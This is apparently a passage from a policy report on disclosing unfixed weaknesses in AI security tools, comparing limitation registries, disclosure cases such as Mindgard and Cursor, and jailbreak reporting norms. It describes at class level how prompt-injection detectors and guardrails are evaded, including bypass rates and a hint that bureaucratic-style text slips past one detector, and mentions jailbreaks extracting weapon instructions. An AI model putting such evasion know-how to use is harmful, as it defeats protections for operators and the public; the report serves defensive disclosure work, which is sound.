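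### RobustML and the paired record

Robust ML, a community-run site from 2018, shows developers' claims about defenses for image classifiers alongside outsiders' tests of them. It covers defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a classifier err. Each row lists a defense, its dataset, its accuracy on unaltered inputs, the developers' claim about its performance under attack, and any third-party analyses.

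Each row also has a threat model, here meaning a precise limit on what the attacker may change. In the row for a defense called Adversarial Logit Pairing, Robust ML allows the attacker to alter every color value in an image by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. The model classified 72% of unaltered images correctly, and its developers claimed it classified 27.9% correctly under attack. Because the limit is written down, an outsider can test that exact claim, and the developers cannot dismiss a bad result by saying the attacker had too much freedom. The project also published software for specifying these limits in code.

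RobustML remained a small volunteer project. Anyone could propose a defense or an analysis, but GitHub lists only three contributors to the project's website. The site's tables cover adversarial examples and never expanded to language-model guardrails. Later projects moved toward leaderboards that run the same attacks on every defense. These take less manual work than collecting separate analyses, but standard attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defense.

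Neither AVID nor Promptfoo puts the developer's claim beside the outside result in its entries on these classifiers. The published information is enough to fill in part of a table comparing claims with results.

| Classifier | Developer's claim | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | Caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from an unfamiliar dataset | Mindgard: evaded or greatly degraded, no rate |
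| Protect AI's detector | Caught 99.74% of injections in 20,000 prompts (version 2) | Mindgard: evaded or greatly degraded, no rate; Meta: 22.2% on a test of protection for agents |
| Vijil's classifier | About 96% accuracy | Mindgard: evaded or greatly degraded, no rate |

The 22.2% for Protect AI's detector comes from Meta's card for its own new classifier, which scored 81.2% on the same test. The figure needs an independent check because Meta was comparing a competitor's product with its own and does not identify which version of the detector it tested. It is still the only number in the right-hand column, and Protect AI's card does not include it.

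The table has no threat-model column because neither Mindgard's summaries nor the developers' cards state what the attacker could do. Limits on the attacker are also harder to define for text than for images. An attacker can change nearly every word of a sentence and keep its meaning, so the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how far the attack departs from the original. Testers can instead record how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker knew about the classifier, as CloneGuard's maintainers did.

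## Whether publishing an unfixed weakness helps defenders or attackers

Both operators and attackers can read a public registry. When a maintainer announces a weakness together with its fix, operators can install the fix, and attackers can exploit the weakness only against those who have not yet done so. When there is no fix, publication helps defenders only if enough of them can protect themselves in another way and attackers learn little new from the entry.

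### Reasons to publish

Publishing an unfixed weakness lets operators add protection the tool lacks. For example, an operator who learns that Microsoft's toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection can remove an agent's permission to post in public channels. Even if few operators read these entries, publishing them can protect many people, because a security team that reads one can change the settings for a whole company.

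Attackers may also know the weakness already, particularly if it is in free software like CloneGuard, which anyone can attack in private. But a skilled group may have used the weakness sparingly for months, and publishing it would then give it to thousands of people who would never have found it.

Another reason to publish a weakness is that a maintainer who has ignored private reports may act once customers start asking questions. This works only if the maintainer can address the weakness. A list of known weaknesses can even relieve the pressure to act, as Google's list for Antigravity may have done.

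Buyers also need published weaknesses to compare tools accurately. *Limitations and Ethical Considerations*, from an open project that tests defenses against prompt injection, makes this case. The project publishes which defenses fail against which kinds of attack. Its maintainers concede that attackers could use the results but believe the benefit is greater, and they note that their 565 test cases use only attack patterns that were already public. Comparisons can still put honest vendors at a disadvantage, since a tool with a dozen published gaps looks worse than a rival that has published none. Outside tests reduce this problem because a vendor cannot avoid them by staying silent.

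### Reasons to hold back

Publishing a weakness saves attackers work, because someone who would have needed days to find a gap in a filter can read about it in a minute. How much it saves depends on how detailed the entry is. If the maintainers write only that a filter misses many attacks in other languages, the attacker still has to compose one that succeeds, but if they include a working example, the attacker can copy it.

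Publishing a weakness is riskier when there is no patch. Users often receive patches automatically and have to do little themselves, whereas a workaround may require them to give up the feature they bought the product for. But secrecy doesn't protect these users either, because they keep relying on the defense without knowing that this attack defeats it, and may give an agent permissions they would otherwise have withheld.

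Some users never read the list, so publishing it raises their risk without helping them. Maintainers can reach more of these users by putting the warning in the installer or the product itself, but they will not reach everyone, as the continuing downloads of Meta's superseded classifier suggest. This objection has no complete answer, but a short calculation shows how many inattentive users it takes to make publication a mistake.

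### A break-even calculation

Suppose attackers successfully exploit the weakness against a given user with probability p0 if it is unpublished, and with probability p1 if it is published and the user does not act on it. Suppose also that a share s of users read the published entry, act on it and become safe. If every successful attack does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to p0 without publication and to (1 − s)p1 with it, so publication lowers expected harm when s is greater than 1 − p0/p1.

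Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user has a 10% chance of becoming a victim if the weakness stays secret (p0), and that each unprotected user has a 15% chance if the maintainer publishes it (p1). Among 1,000 users, secrecy leads to 100 expected victims. Publishing leads to the same number if a third of users protect themselves, because the remaining 667 face a 15% risk. The number falls to 75 if half protect themselves and rises to 135 if only a tenth do.

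Publishing a weakness can reduce the average risk to users while increasing it for those who miss the warning. For example, if half of the users act on the entry, the expected number of victims among the other 500 rises from 50 to 75.

Maintainers can lower p1 by publishing less detail. In the next table, p0 stays at 10%, and the values of p1 are again invented. The last column covers a workaround that halves a user's risk.

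| What the entry contains | p1 | Break-even share if the workaround makes users safe | Break-even share if it halves their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class of weakness | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| The class and the component at fault | 15% | 33% | 67% |
| A working attack | 40% | 75% | Impossible |

If a workaround is only half effective, twice as many users must apply it for the same benefit. If no workaround exists, s is zero, and publication raises expected harm whenever it helps any attacker. Workarounds for prompt injection are usually partial. For example, an operator who stops an agent from sending email closes one route for stolen data but may leave others open.

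The calculation also assumes that the weakness stays open equally long whether or not it is published. If publication makes the maintainer fix it sooner, it can reduce the total number of successful attacks even when no user acts. For example, ten successful attacks a month for a year make 120, while fifteen a month for six months make 90. A weakness in the model itself may have no fix, in which case pressure on the maintainer can at best produce better mitigations.

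A maintainer has to guess p0, p1 and s, but the table still makes some decisions fairly easy. A pessimistic guess about how many people read an entry can still justify publishing it if it names only a class of weakness, but even an optimistic guess may not justify publishing a working attack.

### When fixes are hard

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. They argue that the answer depends, among other things, on whether adequate defenses are possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge independently. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the vendor can write and distribute a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same about AI, where an effective defense may be much harder to find. The defense-testing project makes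 roughly this assumption when it appeals to "the established norms of security research".

Their argument counts heavily against publishing a working attack on a model-level weakness, because no update will stop attackers from using it. It counts less against naming a class of weakness. Someone who reads a registry entry usually runs the tool and can change what it is allowed to do, whereas someone who receives convincing fake messages can't control the model that wrote them. Attackers also already know the broad classes. Anyone who attacks AI agents in 2026 knows about prompt injection, so they learn almost nothing from Microsoft's entry on it, but the entry corrects the launch post for operators.

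Disclosing a narrower class of attack is harder to judge. CloneGuard's maintainers disclosed that the successful attacks imitated bureaucratic documentation, which told attackers what kind of input to try without giving them a working one. At a bypass rate of one in six, an attacker needs six attempts on average if the attempts are independent. If the hint raised the rate to one in two (a guess), the average would fall to two. Saving four attempts matters little to someone who can test the free detector at home, but it would matter more against a hosted service that closes an account after a few suspicious messages.

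Operators can do little with the same hint, since they cannot ban bureaucratic prose. The bypass rate is far more useful to them and less useful to attackers. So Shevlane and Dafoe's concern extends to some entries that contain no working attack, particularly where the detail would not change what an operator does.

The longer a weakness stays open, the more attackers find it for themselves, so publishing an entry about it does less extra harm. The model represents this as a rise in p0 toward p1, which happens whether or not anyone publishes.

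### Attacks after disclosure in ordinary software

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured what attackers did before and after the disclosure of ordinary software flaws, using data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They took publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows programs, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and searched Symantec's download records for the date each file first appeared. A file that was circulating before the flaw became public was evidence of a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw nobody has yet disclosed.

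Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks before disclosure reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Of the flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days.

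Both sides can cite these results. Some attackers had known about the 18 flaws for an average of ten months, while the computers' owners had no warning. But most of the secret attacks had few targets, and far more attacks followed disclosure. Suppose each user's risk grew in proportion to the number of attacks. If attacks doubled, half of all users would have to protect themselves to keep the total risk from rising, and if attacks grew a hundredfold, 99% would. A vendor with an automatic update might get close to 99%, but a maintainer who can offer only a workaround won't.

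The largest multiples probably exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras compared downloads before disclosure with antivirus detections afterwards, which are different measures. They studied only flaws that attackers had already exploited in secret, and only on computers whose owners used Symantec's products and agreed to share data. Some of the flaws may also have become public because the attacks were spreading, in which case the numbers could have risen even without disclosure.

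These results apply only partly to AI registries. An advisory about a software flaw identifies a specific fault in a program, and attackers can learn more by examining the patch. They can then use the same malicious file against every computer that hasn't been updated. A registry entry that names a class of prompt injection gives attackers much less information, and a prompt that works against one model may fail against another. This suggests that attacks would increase less after a registry entry is published than after a software advisory.

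On the other hand, attacks on a weakness with no patch may last longer. Although the ordinary software flaws had patches, 58% of Symantec's detection rules for attacks on them were still producing detections when Bilge and Dumitras finished their study. Their results are a good reason to leave working attacks out of a registry, but only weak evidence about whether to name a class of weakness.

### Mindgard and Cursor

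In July 2026 Mindgard published full details of an unfixed flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. If a developer on Windows opened a project folder from a stranger, the editor could, without asking, run a malicious program planted there. Because this is an implementation flaw, Cursor had the ability to fix it, and the dispute was about why it had not.

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, by Aaron Portnoy, gives the researchers' side. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. A month later, Cursor's head of security explained that an automatic invitation to the company's bug bounty program had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, the platform that hosts the program, but it was closed the next day as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report, and on 20 January it confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates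 in February and March but learned nothing. On 1 June it announced that it intended to publish, and it did so on 14 July.

Portnoy argued that coordinated disclosure only works when there is coordination, and that further silence would leave users with a false sense of safety. He called full disclosure "the nuclear option", for cases in which every other path has failed. As workarounds, he suggested that administrators block the planted program by name and location, and that other users open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. Some of the published detail therefore helped defenders, because administrators needed it to write a blocking rule, though users could follow the virtual machine advice without it.

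Cursor published *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) a day later. The company maintained that the report was out of scope because customers decide which projects to open. It considered the risk narrow because an attack required Windows and a folder that already contained the malicious program. It accepted responsibility for failing to keep the researcher informed and recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

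Cursor's argument that the risk is narrow is weak because, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, developers open strangers' projects every day. Mindgard had not tested Workspace Trust, the recommended setting, so customers could not tell from the two statements whether it would protect them. A company should check that the current release is still vulnerable before publishing full details of an attack, but Mindgard's last test was on 30 April, with version 3.2.16, and Cursor had released version 3.11 on 10 July.

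Publication had quick effects. On 17 July the flaw had a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. The underlying record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), lists Mindgard as the finder. One customer's security team suspended use of the editor. In August Cursor said the editor no longer runs such a planted program when a user opens a folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

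It is less clear that publication caused the fix. The customer whose team had suspended Cursor wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on the company's forum, that press reports quoted a spokesperson as saying the issue was "addressed on July 13, 2026", the day before Mindgard published. But It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was still "addressing this", and Cursor's reply of 15 July did not mention a fix.

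If the date of 13 July is right, Mindgard's threat to publish may have mattered more than the publication itself. Whether or not it is right, five and a half months of private reporting had produced no visible progress, and the fix came within three months of the threat. This supports the argument about pressure reasonably well, though it is a single case. None of these accounts describes a real attack that used the flaw, so the harm done by publication is unknown.

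The customer then had trouble confirming that the problem was fixed. Tests at the customer's company suggested that a recent version no longer ran planted programs, but the security team wanted a statement from Cursor before allowing the editor again. Cursor later confirmed in the same thread that it had changed the underlying behavior, and said it would work on how it communicates such issues.

In January, Cursor could have published a short entry warning Windows users to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment, and later updated it with the fixed version. The flaw was so simple that attackers might have worked out the details from the warning. But by June they had a better hint, because the security company Cymulate had published the same class of flaw in several AI coding tools, including Cursor's command-line program, according to The Hacker News. Mindgard's article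 therefore added less to attackers' knowledge than it would have in January.

Cursor could end the dispute by changing its code. Publicity can't bring about a similar fix for prompt injection, so the case is weak evidence for full disclosure when the weakness lies in the model.

### Jailbreaks that a company can block

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that privately reporting model-level weaknesses can still help. They write that once companies learn about a jailbreak, they "can usually implement a fix". Google takes the opposite view, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

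The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. A company can block a particular jailbreak without making its model immune to jailbreaking. By combining simple public techniques, one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request. Under CERT/CC's definitions, blocking one of them is a mitigation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures for how often companies succeed. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and he finds that even these developers dispute the severity of findings and do not guarantee to act on them.

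A partial fix is still worth waiting for, because the company usually runs the model on its own servers and can protect everyone at once without users installing anything. Publishing the jailbreak before then would protect almost nobody. If the jailbreak extracts instructions for a weapon, the potential victims are members of the public, who have no workaround, so s is close to zero. With prompt injection, the operator who reads the entry is often also the one at risk and can take precautions.

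Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts private, but object to permanent silence. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's covers even resolved cases. Other companies may not answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, included evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media, which helps attackers the most.

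Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why vendors don't disclose unfixed weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that a company's record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs "establish negligence". The same fear could discourage a vendor from keeping a public registry. But this legal risk falls on the vendor, and it is no reason to think users are safer without a registry.

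The two authors ask developers to take four steps:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for judging how severe a jailbreak is, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
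- Regularly share jailbreak data and mitigations with other developers.

Anthropic already does much of this in a separate program for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other vendors about it, and publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays no rewards.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, and they consider FLARE-AI an early step towards it. Its staff would grade reports by a common standard and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would then give the companies limited time to act before anyone published. Afterwards, researchers would receive credit and a reward, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and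 how long each company takes to fix them.

The proposed limit on non-disclosure agreements would also work for a weakness nobody can fix, because researchers could publish a general description after a set period. The description would be about as detailed as a registry entry that names a class of weakness, and the full prompt would stay private.

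## How the registries compare, and norms for keeping one

Maintainers who leave out working attacks still have to make many smaller decisions about what an entry should contain, and the five cases differ on nearly all of them.

| | Microsoft's toolkit | CloneGuard | OpenClaw | Google Antigravity | Mindgard's finding on guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | Vendor | Maintainers | Maintainers | Vendor | Outside researchers and two databases |
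| What qualifies | Gaps the operator must cover, plus some product description | Missed attacks, limits after detection, exclusions from scope | Any threat the maintainers judge feasible | Weaknesses that earn no reward | Public findings about a model |
| Detail | Class, often with an example | Class and cause | Attack route and affected parts | Class and affected settings | Class |
| Measured rate | None | 16.7% (5 of 30) | Direct injection only, from an outside contest | None | None |
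| Workaround | In many entries | General advice | Some, mixed with tasks for developers | None | Only in Promptfoo |
| Status | Planned work in some entries | Some rules marked experimental | Residual-risk rating | None | None |
| Date or version | One entry names a planned version | None beside the rate | A date on the February page | None | Model version mostly missing |
| Credit | Three entries | Maintainers' own tests | Unclear | None | Researchers named in AVID |
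| Route for new entries | Public issue | Unclear | Public issue; private report for exploitable flaws | Report to the reward program | Mostly taken from public work |

Dates and versions are the most neglected fields, although adding them takes almost no effort. It is less surprising that only CloneGuard's maintainers publish a measured rate for their own tool, since that requires a test. Google's list has the fewest fields, probably because Google wrote it for researchers deciding whether to file a report, who don't need a workaround. The people who run the outside databases have no reason to flatter a tool, but they can't easily tell when its developer has changed it.

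### Sorting a report before recording it

When someone reports a weakness, a tool's maintainers have to decide whether to handle it privately as a vulnerability or record it publicly as a limitation. The maintainers of ModelAudit, a free scanner from Promptfoo, have an unusually explicit rule for deciding. ModelAudit looks for malicious code in AI model files, because loading a model in some formats can run commands on the computer. It covers more than 40 formats, according to Promptfoo's *Open sourcing ModelAudit*.

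An unofficial copy of the ModelAudit security policy from March 2026 asks for a private report when the scanner misses harmful behavior in a format or attack class it claims to cover. This applies even if the scanner flags the same file for an unrelated reason. The policy has several exceptions:

- Malicious content that the scanner correctly detects is not a vulnerability.
- False alarms go to the public issue tracker.
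- Misses without a security consequence go there too. The policy's examples are a new way of disguising code and a detection rule that needs tuning.
- Bugs in outside libraries don't count if ModelAudit's own code cannot reach them.

Suppose a researcher builds a model file with a hidden command that the scanner doesn't detect. If the scanner's developers claim it catches hidden commands in that format, she reports the file privately. Otherwise, she presumably uses the public tracker. Basing the choice on those claims makes sense, since users rely on them too. But a new disguise for malicious code in a supported format fits both the rule and one of its exceptions. The rule presumably takes priority, though a researcher could easily post a working bypass in public and believe she had followed the policy.

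The maintainers had narrowed the rule by April. In a later copy of the ModelAudit policy, a miss is a vulnerability only if it "materially defeats" a documented guarantee, a common class of attack or a boundary that users reasonably rely on. The maintainers may still accept private reports of narrower misses, but they don't automatically rate them as severe and may close them as detection improvements. This probably saves them work, but a reporter must judge what users reasonably rely on before she knows where to send her report, and she may have little basis for doing so.

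Under a simpler rule, reporters would privately send the maintainers anything that contains a working bypass, whatever its severity. The maintainers could then open a public issue without the working part. Promptfoo's *Responsible disclosure policy* comes close by telling people not to open public GitHub issues for security reports, but reporters still have to decide what counts as a security report.

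Microsoft gives less guidance on the toolkit's limitations page, where it asks readers to report missing limitations as public issues. mcp-scan is a scanner for the programs that supply agents with tools, and its *Known Limitations* asks for more detail: a public issue with example code and a comparison of the expected and actual results. Code that should raise an alarm but doesn't is often a working bypass of the scanner. The page also ranks classes of evasion by how well they work against the scanner, which gives attackers a useful place to start.

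If a code change can close a privately reported gap, the maintainers follow ordinary coordinated disclosure and publish an advisory with the fix. If it can't, they should set their own date for publishing a registry entry.

### One report, from inbox to entry

In this invented example, Gatepost is a filter that checks incoming email before an agent reads it. On 2 March a researcher, Ines Duarte, privately sends the maintainers 14 emails that the filter let through even though they contained planted instructions. She also reports that the filter skips messages above a certain size.

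The skipped messages result from an implementation flaw. A developer corrects the size check, and on 20 March the maintainers release version 2.4 with an advisory. The 14 emails are a harder problem. The maintainers find that the classifier scores them as harmless because they read like routine business mail. Retraining the classifier might catch more such emails, but not all.

Duarte's 14 successes don't show how often the filter fails, because she may have left out the emails it caught. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, warn that a reporter's samples can be biased in this way. So the maintainers ask how many emails she tried, and she sends all 40. The filter missed 35% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%.

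For each detail, the maintainers ask whether knowing it would change what an operator does. An operator has no use for the 40 emails, so the maintainers keep them in a private test set. They also don't mention that the successful emails imitate business mail. That detail, like CloneGuard's hint about bureaucratic documentation, would help attackers more than operators. They do tell the makers of similar filters privately, because the same emails may get past those products.

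The maintainers publish the miss rate, which affects operators' decisions. They also state that version 2.4 does not close this gap, because operators who read the advisory might otherwise assume the update fixed both problems.

| Field | Finished entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | GP-014 (permanent, never reused) |
| Weakness | The classifier misses some planted instructions that lack the usual signs of an attack |
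| Kind | Model-level; no complete fix known |
| Affected versions | All versions up to and including 2.4, at the default threshold |
| Measured rate | 14 of 40 missed (35%); the attacker knew how the filter worked and sent each email once |
| Workaround | After the agent reads outside mail, require a person to approve any message it sends outside the company |
| Residual risk | Planted text can still distort the agent's summaries and internal replies |
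| Status | Open; the maintainers plan to retrain the classifier, which should lower the rate but not to zero |
| Dates | Reported 2 March; tested on 2.4 on 18 March; published 20 March; next review 20 June |
| Credit | Ines Duarte, with her permission |

The entry still gives attackers some information. At a 35% miss rate, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if an email gets through, the workaround protects against outgoing leaks because it doesn't depend on the filter catching the email.

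### Keeping entries current

Querycop, which checks database queries and can hold dangerous ones for approval, keeps fixed limitations on its *Known Limitations* page. Two entries are marked "[Resolved]" and explain what changed. This would help people still running an old release if the entries said which release contained the fix. The page's dated change history records additions but not when limitations were resolved. Two different entries are numbered 8, so a reference to "limitation 8" is ambiguous.

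The entry on Querycop's AI risk scores is a good model for describing a weakness that nobody can fully fix. The maintainers classify prompt injection as an accepted risk. They say a crafted query may influence the explanation the AI gives a human reviewer, but the server raises the score if it is suspiciously low and the query contains certain destructive commands. As a workaround, operators can require a person to approve all destructive queries.

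A later entry, added on 18 June 2026, weakens this reassurance. In it, the maintainers concede that their keyword checks may not recognize every destructive operation. If the checks miss one, the server may not correct a manipulated score. An operator has to read both entries to work this out, so the maintainers should link them.

The software agentic-workflows-v2 runs agents rather than protecting them. According to its *Known Limitations* page, its maintainers instead remove an entry once they have fixed the problem, and link the fix from the changelog. This keeps the list short but makes it less useful to anyone who hasn't upgraded. It would be better to move fixed entries to a separate part of the page and give the version that contains each fix.

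Most of the project's open entries give the risk, a workaround and a status. For instance, one of its automatic speed tests passes even when nobody has measured anything, so an unmeasured new version can appear to meet its speed target. As a workaround, developers can check the number of samples themselves, and the maintainers plan to require a minimum. The page covers version 0.3.0, and the maintainers last verified it on 22 April 2026. A "last verified" date is more useful than the date of the last edit, because maintainers can confirm that an old entry still applies without changing its text.

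ArmorClaw, an add-on that restricts what an OpenClaw agent can do, also ties its page to a version. The developers sort threats to version 0.3.0 into those they address, those they partly address and those outside the product's scope. They state that the assessment is their own and that they cannot currently afford an outside audit, so an operator knows how much weight to give the page. They also promise to publish a log of their own attack tests before they reopen sign-ups.

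Some of ArmorClaw's gaps are under the wrong heading. The developers list a monthly spending limit under threats they have addressed, but below that heading they concede that the limit doesn't stop the agent's main sequence of model calls, a control they plan to add in version 0.3.1. This item belongs under "partially addressed", because someone who reads only the headings would expect a hard limit on all spending.

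### Two models from ordinary security

Security teams recorded the gaps in their defenses before language models were common. In 2017 Palantir, a data-analysis company, published its *Alerting and Detection Strategy Framework*, a template for documenting the rules that detect intruders. One field, "Blind Spots and Assumptions", lists the conditions under which a rule may fail to raise an alarm. For example, a rule that looks for a suspicious program may depend on every computer sending its logs. The person who writes the rule fills in the field before the team starts using the rule. AI developers could do the same, because people are less likely to forget a required field than a separate page they have to write later.

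Microsoft's list for App Control, a Windows feature that allows only approved programs to run, gives more detail than most AI registries. Attackers can use certain legitimate programs, including some debugging and build tools, to run code that App Control would otherwise block. Microsoft names the programs, thanks researchers who reported such bypasses, and supplies rules for blocking them. Publishing the names also helps attackers, but administrators can apply the rules quickly. Microsoft recommends that organizations block the programs unless they need them, so those that need them still face some risk.

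Maintainers can sometimes supply a ready-made rule that limits the damage from a weakness in a model, even though an administrator can't block the weakness by program name. Microsoft, for example, could add a sample policy against the Slack leak to entry 1 of the toolkit's page.

### Proposed standards and their adoption

In September 2025, Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post with advice on programs through which outsiders report ways around an AI system's safeguards. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The agencies want developers to have mature security management before they start such a program, since developers without it may mishandle the reports.

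Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the main principles. Developers should define the program's scope clearly, look for weaknesses themselves and deal with the first ones before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. Google's Antigravity list came only after the first reports. The principles are not binding. The agencies also left open how public such programs should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will run. Maintainers have to answer both questions whenever they write a registry entry.

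Cattell and colleagues propose putting the registry in the model card. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope, so the vendor must first write both down. The intent describes what the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope lists known issues that the vendor cannot or will not resolve within a year. In one sample entry, a malware detector is vulnerable to packed programs, whose code is compressed or disguised, and the vendor plans no mitigation.

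A person who finds a flaw submits inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The vendor checks the samples, then decides whether the behavior falls within the scope and violates the intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data too sensitive for the reporter to see. If the vendor accepts the report, it keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, because a problem fixed in one version can return in the next.

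A vendor could abuse this system by excluding every inconvenient weakness from scope. The one-year limit would help if vendors had to justify each exclusion again when the year ended, but Cattell and colleagues don't require this. They do propose a "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if the vendor never planned for it. Such a clause would make it harder for a vendor to exclude a product's default setting, as Google did with Antigravity. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial with vendors and independent adjudicators for DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in August 2024.

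Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) at the software company Red Hat took up much of this design in *Building Trust* and added VEX. They ask model providers to issue VEX statements about known vulnerabilities in their models, so that security software could check automatically whether a company runs an affected model. For harmful behavior that isn't a security vulnerability, they suggest a new format, HEX, but say it needs more research before anyone can use it.

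VEX suits model-level weaknesses poorly because its four statuses (affected, unaffected, fixed and under investigation) cannot express a miss rate. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also suggest "guardrails in place" as a possible justification for a hazard's status. A provider that used this justification to declare a model unaffected could mislead operators, because a guardrail like CloneGuard's detector still misses some attacks. The provider could instead mark the model as affected and link to a registry entry that gives the miss rate.

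*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with an earlier stage, getting a report to the people who need it. It compares 12 existing reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the weakness or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

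The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a machine-readable report that the finder can download or send to several developers, databases and government bodies at once. Sending it widely is useful when one attack works against several companies' models, but it also gives more people a working attack, so the finder should choose the recipients carefully. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its own server.

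Several organizations that Longpre and colleagues consulted have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. But the researchers leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling. FLARE-AI isn't a registry, so somebody still has to write the public entry and keep it current.

### How common each norm is

The next table covers the five cases and the four smaller lists from Querycop, agentic-workflows-v2, ArmorClaw and mcp-scan, along with ModelAudit's policy and the App Control list where they apply. "Widespread" means most of the nine AI records follow the norm, and "occasional" means at least one example exists. The sample is small and favors projects that publish something, so the norms are probably rarer among AI tools in general.

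| Norm | How common | Examples and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the class and leave out working attacks | Widespread | mcp-scan's request for example code is an exception |
| Include a workaround | Widespread | Google's list and AVID's entries on the guardrails have none |
| Take working bypasses privately | Occasional | OpenClaw for flaws that cross a boundary; ModelAudit for serious misses |
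| State the status of each entry | Occasional | Querycop, agentic-workflows-v2 |
| Give a version or a date of verification | Occasional | ArmorClaw, agentic-workflows-v2 |
| Publish a measured rate | Occasional | CloneGuard; OpenClaw for direct injection |
| Credit the finder | Occasional | Microsoft's toolkit, AVID |
| Keep fixed entries visible | Occasional | Querycop |
| Supply a blocking rule with the entry | Occasional | Microsoft's App Control list, outside AI |
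| Let an independent panel settle disputes | Only proposed | Cattell and colleagues; Barton-Cooper and Gleave for jailbreak severity |
| Rerun reported attacks on every new version | Only proposed | Cattell and colleagues |
| Publish machine-readable statements about models | Only proposed | Sidhpurwala and colleagues |

A small project could adopt most of the less common norms in an afternoon. Versions and dates should come first, because without them an operator cannot tell whether the other information still applies. Next comes a private way to report working bypasses, since maintainers can't take back an attack once it is posted publicly. Measuring how often attacks succeed takes more effort, but even 30 or 40 attempts can show that a filter is too weak to be the only barrier.

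### What EU law requires

Two European laws make parts of these norms mandatory. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for selecting job applicants, to give the organizations that use it instructions describing its capabilities and limits. The instructions must include the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

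These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones.

Article 13 doesn't require a public registry, since the instructions go to the organizations that use the system. It will also rarely apply directly to a prompt-injection filter, because under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. But if a provider puts such a filter inside a high-risk hiring system, a known 35% miss rate affects that system's cybersecurity and belongs in the instructions.

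The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Annex II requires manufacturers to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, and to give them a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities. Annex I requires manufacturers to document vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, publish information about those they have fixed, and have a policy on coordinated disclosure. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product.

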